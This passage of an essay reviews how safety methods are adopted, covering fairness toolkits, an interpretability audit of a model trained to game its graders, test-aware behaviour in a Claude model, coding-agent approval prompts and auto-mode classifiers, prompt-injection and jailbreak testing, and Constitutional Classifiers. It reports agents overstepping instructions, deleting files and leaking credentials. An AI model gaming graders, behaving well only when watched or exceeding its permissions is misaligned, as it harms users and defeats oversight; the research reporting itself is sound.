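A practitioner who reads the results correctly may still have no power over the model. Participants told Balayn and colleagues that they could point out harms, but whoever had requested the model had the final say on using it. Some did fairness work as volunteers within their companies. One participant had told a manager in an interview that a music service should recommend music worth listening to. The manager replied that this was idealistic and that the company was all about revenue.

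In the survey by Holstein and colleagues, only 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness a lot of priority or more, while 36% said it gave it none. Interviewees said their teams looked for security risks in advance but usually dealt with unfairness after customers complained. One software engineer said a team finds out about unfairness "if someone raises hell online".

Explanations also rarely reached the people whom the models judged. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with about 50 people from some 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanations, and the other 30 or so described how their organisations used them. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most. One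 co-author, Peter Eckersley, had helped design the protocol behind Let's Encrypt.

The most common users of explanations were the engineers who built the models. Of eight uses the study lists, five served engineers and three served loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. None served loan applicants or the people posting the content.

Explanations helped engineers. At a company that analysed video of drivers' faces, engineers used them to discover that a model meant to detect raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. But an insurer that wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums could not make the method work. The calculation was too slow, and it kept picking out the same few unusual drivers, who influenced everyone's premium. Better tools might have solved these technical problems. At other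 organisations, executives had promoted explanations, but producing one sometimes became a formality.

In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) tried to change how companies made decisions. They worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies in 14 interviews and 27 workshops. Most fairness work in these companies depended on individuals who cared about it, and raising a problem could hurt them. One participant said, "I get paid to go fast," and another described having to be an "annoying squeaky wheel".

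Participants hoped that a checklist would make it normal to raise concerns, so that nobody had to be a troublemaker. They also feared that teams would just tick the boxes, as some had done with security checklists. Other industries had seen similar problems. Airline pilots skipped items on pre-flight checklists or ran several together, which contributed to crashes in the 1980s, and some surgeons at first refused to use checklists at all.

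Madaio and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions and numerical targets in their checklist. In the first item, teams consider who the system they are planning might harm, and how. The researchers grouped the items by stage of development, from the first idea to maintenance after release, so that teams could discuss them at points where they already paused. Participants still expected some items to be difficult, especially consulting the people a system would affect and monitoring its fairness after release. They also thought a checklist would work only if senior managers made fairness a priority.

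### What happened after the redesigns

Better design can address much of the poor fit, for example by making toolkits accept more kinds of data, and some of the misreading, for example by using simpler models that produce clearer charts. But managers can still refuse to delay a product, even when a checklist gives junior employees a reason to raise concerns.

Researchers have tested few of these improvements for their effect on finished products. The checklist went through two rounds of revision with practitioners, but its designers did not measure whether teams who used it built fairer systems. Guidance written for every kind of system can be too vague to use, so Madaio, Chen and colleagues later studied how practitioners adapted a general checklist to their own work (*Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*).

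*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) had ten practitioners try a tool based on how people explain things to one another. Most used it successfully to answer questions, but they struggled with the concepts behind it, such as how likely each outcome was before the model saw any evidence. The researchers concluded that even experienced practitioners need a well-designed tutorial. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show that the tool worked better than older ones.

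In 2020, Kaur and colleagues proposed interactive tools that would let people ask follow-up questions instead of only looking at charts. By 2024, Google, Microsoft and IBM all offered toolkits with interactive features, such as comparing one person's data with another's. Yet Kaur and colleagues (2024) wrote that studies still found people misusing and over-trusting interpretability tools. Those studies covered different tools and users, so they don't rule out that interactivity helped somewhat. Toolkit designers can rarely answer such questions with large randomised experiments like Chrome's, because a team may take months to build a model and the model's users may never learn that it was unfair.

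### Looking inside language models

Kaur's participants examined a model with named inputs, such as age and education. Large language models compute with billions of internal numbers that have no names, so researchers now look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to recognisable ideas. One common tool, a sparse autoencoder, separates a model's internal activity into many such patterns, and researchers label each one by reading the text that activates it.

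In March 2025, the AI lab Anthropic planted a problem in a language model to test whether people could find it, much as Kaur's team had done with data scientists. It trained the model to pursue a hidden goal of pleasing the automated graders used in training by exploiting their known flaws. Four teams of researchers then audited the model without knowing the goal, and three of them found it. The fourth team could only converse with the model, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data. The successful teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data, so their success does not show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

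Anthropic used interpretability to check Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025. The system card, a report that a lab publishes about a new model, describes internal patterns linked to the model recognising that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed some of these patterns, the model behaved worse in some tests. Its good behaviour in ordinary tests may therefore have depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. The researchers could not have learned this from its answers alone.

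Specialists do these audits, often working alongside the people who make the tools, so the tools are more likely to suit their work than they were for the product teams of 2018. Auditors can still misread the results, because the label on a pattern is someone's interpretation of what it represents. When a lab audits its own model, it also decides whether the findings are serious enough to delay the release.

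## Approval prompts in AI coding agents, 2025 to 2026

Specialists audit a model before its release, but its users do much of the checking afterwards. A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing files and running commands on a programmer's computer. If Alice asks one to fix a bug in her online shop, it might read the code, change a file, install a missing library and run the tests. The usual protection is an approval prompt. Before an action that could do damage, the agent shows Alice the command and waits for her to approve or reject it.

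*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found approval prompts in 15 of 21 agents on the market in April 2026. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including cases of wiped drives and leaked credentials. Of the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss.

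### How people answered the prompts

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most commands are harmless, so approving them is usually right, as clicking through was for most certificate warnings. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands. It doesn't show that they were catching dangers, because they may have rejected many plans in favor of a different approach.

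Many users also avoided the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered every command starting with "python", which permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts altogether. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which makes the rival agent Codex, found the same "python" rule among a sizable minority of its internal users.

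Even users who read prompts carefully can't always judge them. A routine build command may run code from many third-party libraries, and the prompt shows only the command, not the files it will touch.

### A second model as reviewer

In March 2026, Anthropic released auto mode, in which a second model, called the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in the user's place.

1. Actions that only read files go ahead, as do those covered by a user's narrow rules. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit anything.
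2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can reverse them.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier. Its first stage gives a bare yes or no, and errs towards blocking.
4. If the first stage blocks an action, the second stage reasons about it at more length and may allow it.
5. If the second stage also blocks it, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user.

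The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something.

Anthropic tested the two-stage classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The false positive rate, or the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked, was 8.5% for the first stage alone and 0.4% for both stages together. If each block interrupted the user, an agent taking 200 harmless actions would cause 17 interruptions on average with the first stage alone and fewer than one with both.

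Adding the second stage also lets through more of the dangerous actions. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the false negative rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous. Out of a million actions, the first stage alone would stop 93 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 85,000 harmless ones. Both stages together would stop 83 dangerous ones and about 4,000 harmless ones.

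The second stage therefore avoids roughly 8,000 wrong blocks for each extra dangerous action it lets through. If the agent takes ten seconds to find another way after each wrong block, 8,000 of them would delay it by about 22 hours in total. That delay is worse than losing a few hours' work but not as bad as losing a company's database.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison between the classifier and people. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a custom environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

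The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. The published counts also show how often the two agreed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation is the most likely reason for the decline, but people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the decline may come from differences between testers.

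The 13.6% probably understates how careful programmers are in their own work, since the testers were not risking their own code or data. In the 2007 banking study, people using their own accounts behaved more securely than people playing a role. The planted commands also suited the classifier, because it could recognise them without knowing what the user wanted. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the result means little without a false positive rate, which Anthropic measured only on other data.

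Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome. It says Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. Even so, these objections could not easily account for such a large gap. If programmers working on their own code stopped such commands four times as often as the testers did, they would still stop only 54% of them.

Anthropic's data from real use is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode and, as Anthropic advises, may have kept manual approval for riskier work, where more could be damaged.

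### From option to default

Anthropic first offered auto mode to Team customers, as an opt-in research preview, and recommended using it in isolated environments (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall 2026, *PSA*). On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on those plans the following week. By December, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, new versions of Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan, both at the command line and in the code editor VS Code.

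Users who had set a different default kept it, though some were asked once whether to switch. The change therefore mostly affected people who had never set one. Those who approved everything by habit probably gained protection, but those who read every command may have lost some. Anthropic had acknowledged the possible loss in March, when it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews each action.

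Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems, and suggests manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. But this review is now opt-in, so a programmer about to change a live payment system has to remember to switch it on.

### Harder tests and other vendors

The share of dangerous actions the classifier misses depends heavily on the test.

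| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Planted commands in the August experiment | 11% |
| Real cases of agents overstepping | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks, actions the classifier reviewed | 70.3% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks, all actions | 81% |

The last two figures come from an independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026). Ji, Li and colleagues wrote 128 requests that had a clear goal but left open how much the agent could touch or how much risk it could take, then examined 253 actions that changed something. More than a third were edits inside the project, which auto mode does not send to the classifier. The classifier also wrongly blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it reviewed.

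Ji and colleagues stress that their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workloads were so different. Anthropic took its 52 cases from sessions where an employee had rejected the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the true rate for actions like these could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Ambiguous requests make that mistake more likely.

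Wang and colleagues argue that no model can fully solve this problem, because the request may not include everything the user meant. When Alice asks an agent to "clean up the old versions", she knows whether that includes the copies her colleagues use, but the classifier has to infer it. Her knowledge helps only if she reads the approval prompt.

Anthropic also involved outside testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with invented cases. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with auto mode off, so the models themselves account for most of the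 resistance.

OpenAI made a similar choice. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach, and asks the user before stepping outside. In April 2026, OpenAI added Auto-review, in which a separate agent answers these requests. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer requests for the other 720, but Auto-review approved 713 of them. Of the seven it rejected, Codex found a safer alternative for four and asked the user about three.

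Auto-review caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far. OpenAI warns that it does not guarantee security and is not designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Both labs' systems can therefore reduce accidents without showing that the underlying model is trustworthy.

Other vendors have set different defaults. In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot ask before changing a project file, while Cursor and OpenCode do not. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that they could neither inspect nor control much.

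### What programmers say they do

Independent surveys suggest that many programmers know they approve too easily. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People probably overstate their care in surveys, so the true figures may be worse.

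About three-quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, to delete or to gain extra privileges, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

Developers who review code carefully do not seem to bring the same care to approval prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 201 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving six of seven types of action less carefully than other developers did. Knowing about past incidents was not associated with greater care, though heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. As with phishing training, teaching developers about the risks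 may do little to change how they respond to prompts.

### Rules, narrower permissions and undo

Another way to reduce prompts is to let people decide in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions, such as reading private messages. One group approved every action and another got help from an automatic reviewer. The third group wrote "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

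| Group | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Automatic reviewer | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The rules did worst because people rarely used them to decide anything. People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. "Never" would have blocked every unrequested use of private data without affecting the task, but only ten of 35 people chose it. They couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule. The four categories were also broad, so more specific rules might work better. The rules' disadvantage compared with the automatic reviewer could be due to chance.

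People asked to review every action in Yan's study blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. The studies used different actions, but Yan's participants also saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and had no other work to do. People may be much better reviewers when an agent's prompts are few and clear.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system designed to make each approval more precise. If an agent tries to email a brochure, most systems let the user allow either that one email or every future email. ConLeash also lets the user allow future emails only to that recipient and only with files from the brochure's folder, and it asks again if the agent goes beyond those limits. In a test, the 16 participants granted these limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted blanket ones in an ordinary system, and 15 preferred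 ConLeash. Their preference doesn't show that they would catch more dangerous actions, but an agent can do less damage with a standing permission that covers only one folder.

Zhong and colleagues instead let the agent work and made its changes reversible. Their file system, YoloFS, holds every change in a temporary area until the user accepts it. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. Undo can't take back a password an agent has already sent to someone else, so YoloFS still asks before the agent reads sensitive files.

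## Whether AI safety methods need the same work before AI labs adopt them

Claude Code's automatic reviewer reached many programmers because Anthropic built it into a product and turned it on for them. Most AI safety methods start as research papers, and an AI lab (a company that trains the most capable models) has to build them into its own systems. The lab's engineers are then the users. They may skip a good method because it is slow or awkward, just as most people skipped PGP. But a lab may also not adopt a method because it has little reason to, has never heard of it, or doubts that it works.

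### What a safety method costs a lab

A safety method can use extra computing power, delay a release, make the model refuse harmless requests or take up engineers' time. Even a method that needs little computing power to run can be inconvenient to set up if the lab has to rewrite its training software or hire people to label thousands of examples.

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research groups these drawbacks together as lost "usefulness". Its *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a lab that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness, and so picks the methods that reduce risk most for each unit of usefulness lost. The lab may share the researchers' worries but be racing a competitor, or it may care less and make only the concessions its staff demand.

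Suppose a lab will let safety raise its costs by at most 5%. Method A removes 20% of some risk and adds 1% to costs. Method B removes 40% of the risk but adds 10%, so the lab adopts only A. People who want B adopted can persuade the lab to spend more, or they can do follow-on work that cuts B's cost to 4%, so the lab can afford both.

Redwood Research adds that staff at AI companies often complain that safety researchers make impractical suggestions. This evidence is second-hand, but it is what one would expect if researchers designed methods without much thought for the engineers who would have to use them.

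### Making a classifier cheap enough to use

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how much a safety method's drawbacks can be reduced once it works. The classifiers are models that check a chatbot's conversations and block answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Chatbots are trained to refuse such requests, but people find ways of asking, called jailbreaks, that get around the training. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden subjects, had a language model generate example conversations from it, and trained the classifiers on those conversations.

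In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) first tested a prototype that put strength before convenience. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and none found one. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Anthropic conceded in its announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), that such a system might not be practical to deploy.

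The researchers then added many more harmless subjects to the constitution, adjusted the blocking thresholds, and built the classifiers from a smaller model. A revised version covering only chemical weapons refused more than 95% of test jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computation, which Sharma and colleagues considered practical. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these increases had "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

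Cunningham and colleagues' own version works in two stages. The first is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the chatbot already computes while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with a separate model's score. They compared this design with three others.

| Design | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Share of real queries refused |
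|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, separate checks on questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing cost of the final design at about 1%. If a lab spends $1 million a month answering queries, the 2025 classifiers would add $237,000 to the bill and the final design about $10,000. The final design refuses 14 more queries in every 100,000 than the third design, but it costs an eighth as much and testers found fewer serious weaknesses in it.

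The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represented only about 19 extra refusals and was not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the earlier type of system on real traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. These averages also hide differences between users. The 2025 classifiers affected chemistry questions more noticeably, so a chemistry teacher might find them much more annoying than the average user.

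This case supports the view that methods need follow-on work, since the first strong version was unusable and only later versions could be used. However, that work consisted of cutting running costs and false alarms, and it didn't require studying the engineers. Anthropic also had an unusual reason to persist, because its own policy allows it to release a model that could help people make such weapons only if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A cheaper classifier therefore made it easier to sell better models.

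Other labs can't simply install the probe, because it reads the internal numbers of one particular chatbot. Each lab would have to train its own, and Sharma and colleagues left some details out of their paper for security reasons.

### A safety method that improved the product

Labs adopted human-feedback training early, although it was inconvenient. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the lab trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers intended this to make models behave as people want, and it also made models much better at following instructions. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* credits it with enabling chatbots and making labs profitable.

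Collecting people's preferences is difficult and costly, but labs did it anyway because it gave them a better product. Later work made the method cheaper. Developers often replace the human judges with a model, and direct preference optimisation removes the need for a separate reward model. Labs adopted the method before it was convenient, whereas the PGP studies would suggest that convenience has to come first.

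Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Security practices in AI development* that human-feedback training is good for developing products but can't guarantee safety. The people comparing answers make mistakes and contradict one another, the model trained on their choices may learn the wrong lesson, and nobody can anticipate every harmful request. The spread of this training is therefore good evidence that labs adopt profitable methods, but weak evidence that they adopt methods that make models safe.

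### Shared tools for testing models

Some organisations have tried to reduce the engineering work. In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, released Inspect, free software for testing what AI models can do and how they behave. Inspect has a companion collection of ready-made tests. Its maintainers wrote in a funding appeal on Manifund that without the collection, researchers would have to run unmaintained code from many separate projects. The collection had more than 90 tests in September 2025. It now has more than 200, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*.

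Apollo Research already had testing software designed for its own needs when it decided to switch to Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists the company's worries about changing: weeks of work to move existing tests, less control over the design, and a longer wait for new features. Apollo also disliked that Inspect put less emphasis on catching certain programming errors automatically.

Apollo changed its mind after a three-month trial. Inspect could run Apollo's tests at scale, and Apollo expected it to gain features that would have taken Apollo months to build alone. Apollo also valued the support from Inspect's team, which often answered complex questions within minutes or hours and added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. Apollo had found it painful to convert its tests into the formats its partners used, and this problem shrinks as more organisations choose the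 same software.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect, and other governments also use Inspect. All of these users are evaluators, whose main job is testing. There is less evidence about labs. In 2024, UK AISI wrote that Inspect's contributors, then a little over 50, included leading labs, but it didn't name them. UK AISI also lists Petri, Anthropic's tool for automatically generating scenarios that test a model's behaviour, among the extensions to Inspect, so Anthropic's engineers thought it worth making Petri work with software that other people use. But the list doesn't show how many labs run Petri, or whether a bad result has ever delayed a release.

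### Whether expert labs need the help

There are only a few leading labs, and their engineers are highly skilled, whereas Let's Encrypt had to work for millions of website owners, many of whom had never heard of a certificate. A lab can write its own software to connect a method to its systems, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. Coding agents may make this even faster, but installing a method faster doesn't stop it from refusing too many harmless requests.

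However, skilled programmers have still made mistakes. Amazon's and PayPal's programmers switched off a security check by misreading a setting, and Anthropic's engineers made a similar error while testing their prototype. The classifier correctly flagged harmful answers, but a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) before the answer stopped. One tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced the result to this fault. Anthropic invented the method and still connected it wrongly, so another lab working from the published paper could easily do the same.

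Expert time is also scarce. Redwood Research thinks it reasonably likely that a small number of people at AI companies, using techniques that need few resources, will produce an important part of the risk reduction. If better software saves one of them two weeks on one method, that person can spend the time on another. Apollo's engineers, also experts, gave up working software to avoid building everything themselves.

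### Incentives and secrecy

Convenience matters less if a lab has little to gain from safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which looks for lessons for AI in earlier disasters, argues that organisations often see safety work as something that adds cost and delays projects, and so put their effort into improving what the product does. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors already knew that a rubber seal could fail in the cold, so an easier way to test the seal would probably not have saved the shuttle.

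Outside pressure can help but may lead a lab to choose the wrong methods. Redwood Research points out that a company under pressure from regulators or the public will try to satisfy them, whether or not that reduces risk. In the earlier example, suppose a method C removes only 2% of the risk, but an inspector can easily confirm that the lab uses it. The lab may spend its budget on C and ignore B even after researchers have made B cheap. Phishing training survives partly for this reason. The essay's author has become less hopeful about relying on cheap techniques and now puts relatively more weight on pushing companies to accept larger costs.

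Still, how much cost matters depends on a lab's incentives. A lab with a weak reason to use a method might accept a 1% rise in computing costs but not a 24% rise. Follow-on work that lowers costs therefore has the most effect on labs that care somewhat, and little on labs that don't care at all or would accept almost any cost.

Secrecy is another possible barrier, because a lab can't adopt a method that a competitor has kept to itself. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects conflicting accounts from people at three labs. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk. The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind delays "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. A lead researcher at Anthropic said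 staff are generally very free to publish, but have to weigh whether a paper is worth the effort.

The essay suggests that a lab might even hide a method it considers too expensive, to avoid criticism for not using it. It gives no confirmed example, and says that ordinary reasons such as lack of time probably explain most unpublished work. Another such reason is that researchers may not bother to write up engineering improvements that don't seem new. If so, the work that makes a method practical is what other labs are least likely to see, and each lab has to repeat it.

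### Methods that may not work

PGP's cryptography was sound, so anyone who managed to use the program correctly got the protection it was designed to provide. But a lab that correctly applies the best available training method still can't be sure that its model is safe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company had failed to notice. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic was less confident about its training methods, and judged it only "somewhat unlikely" that they had produced unknown pervasive misalignment in these models. Its stronger conclusion also relied on experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones. One limitation Anthropic listed was that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, which would make good behaviour in tests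 weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

An outside check on such claims is only as good as the evidence behind it. METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's report, so they relied on the company's account of its evidence rather than on their own tests. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic has since described giving independent evaluators more access to information, and METR expects to do later reviews on different terms.

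If nobody can tell whether a training method has removed a dangerous tendency, making the method cheaper or easier to use only spreads that uncertainty to more labs. More testing also has limits. A computer program with 30 independent yes-or-no branches has more than a billion possible paths, too many to check one by one. Spelda and Stritecky argue that testing a language model is similar, since a sample of its answers can't guarantee how it will respond to every future request.

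Making an unproven method convenient can also do harm. For example, regulators wrote phishing training into their standards before large trials showed how little it achieved. A lab that installs a convenient but ineffective safeguard may feel justified in releasing a model it would otherwise have held back.

This objection is much stronger for alignment training than for methods like Constitutional Classifiers. The classifiers have a narrow job, and testers can count how often they fail at it, so reducing their cost is a sensible next step. Alignment training is meant to shape how a model behaves everywhere, including in situations that nobody has tested. Before working on its cost, researchers need better ways to find out whether it has worked, though cheap, well-built testing tools would help them do that too.

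### Organisations that use the models

Organisations other than labs also need safety methods. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by someone who works at a software company, argues that more safety specialists should join the banks, hospitals and other businesses that use AI models. Some dangers arise only in those businesses. For example, an agent can delete a bank's customer records only if someone at the bank has given it permission.

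The essay's best precedent comes from banking. In 2011, US regulators told banks to manage the risks of the mathematical models they use, including models built by other companies. The European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk uses of AI, such as credit scoring. From December 2027, organisations that use AI for these purposes will have to monitor it, keep logs and assign competent people to oversee it.

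The case for usability work is stronger for organisations like hospitals than for labs. A hospital can't retrain a model or build its own testing software, so it depends on methods that someone else has made simple, much as small website owners depended on their hosting companies. The essay cites a 2025 survey of more than 670 professionals, which found that about 77% of organisations were working on AI governance. Roughly half of the people doing this work were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance roles, and many of them would presumably struggle with software written for machine-learning researchers.

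Sending specialists to these organisations would not replace work at the labs. The essay accepts that interpretability research, for example, needs access to a model's internals and large amounts of computing power, which are mostly at the labs. Its precedents show only that regulators made operators responsible for safety. Banks had to check their models after 2011, but this requirement isn't evidence of how well they did it.

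### What a study of lab engineers would measure

None of this evidence comes from observing engineers at AI labs decide whether to use a safety method, and there may be no published study of this kind. Apollo's account is the closest, but it covers one decision by an evaluator, and Apollo also wanted to encourage others to make the same choice. The interviews with ordinary software companies suggest that time pressure and managers' priorities would matter at labs too, but a lab's engineers may have more influence than most engineers.

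A study could begin with the methods that a lab considered over a year, including those it rejected. Researchers would record who proposed each one, who made the decision and what reasons they gave. They would then need to check those reasons against other evidence, since "too expensive" is an easier thing to tell an interviewer than "nobody here cared". For the methods that engineers tried, the researchers could measure:

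- how many hours it took to get from the published paper to a working version;
- how much computing power and delay the method added, and how many harmless requests it refused;
- how many mistakes the engineers made in connecting it, and how many of these they noticed;
- whether the lab was still using it six months later.

An experiment could help distinguish between the rival explanations. Some teams would receive only the paper and its research code, and others would also get a packaged version with good documentation and someone to answer questions. If many more teams adopted the packaged version, inconvenience must have been holding them back. If hardly anyone used either, the researchers could give a third group strong evidence that the method works, to see whether doubt was the obstacle. If teams still didn't use a method that was inexpensive, convenient and proven, that would suggest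 the obstacle was their incentives.

There are too few leading labs to compare whole companies in this way, so researchers would have to assign different versions to teams within each lab. Engineers could then pass the better version to colleagues on other teams. The researchers would also need a lab willing to let outsiders watch its decisions and publish what they found.
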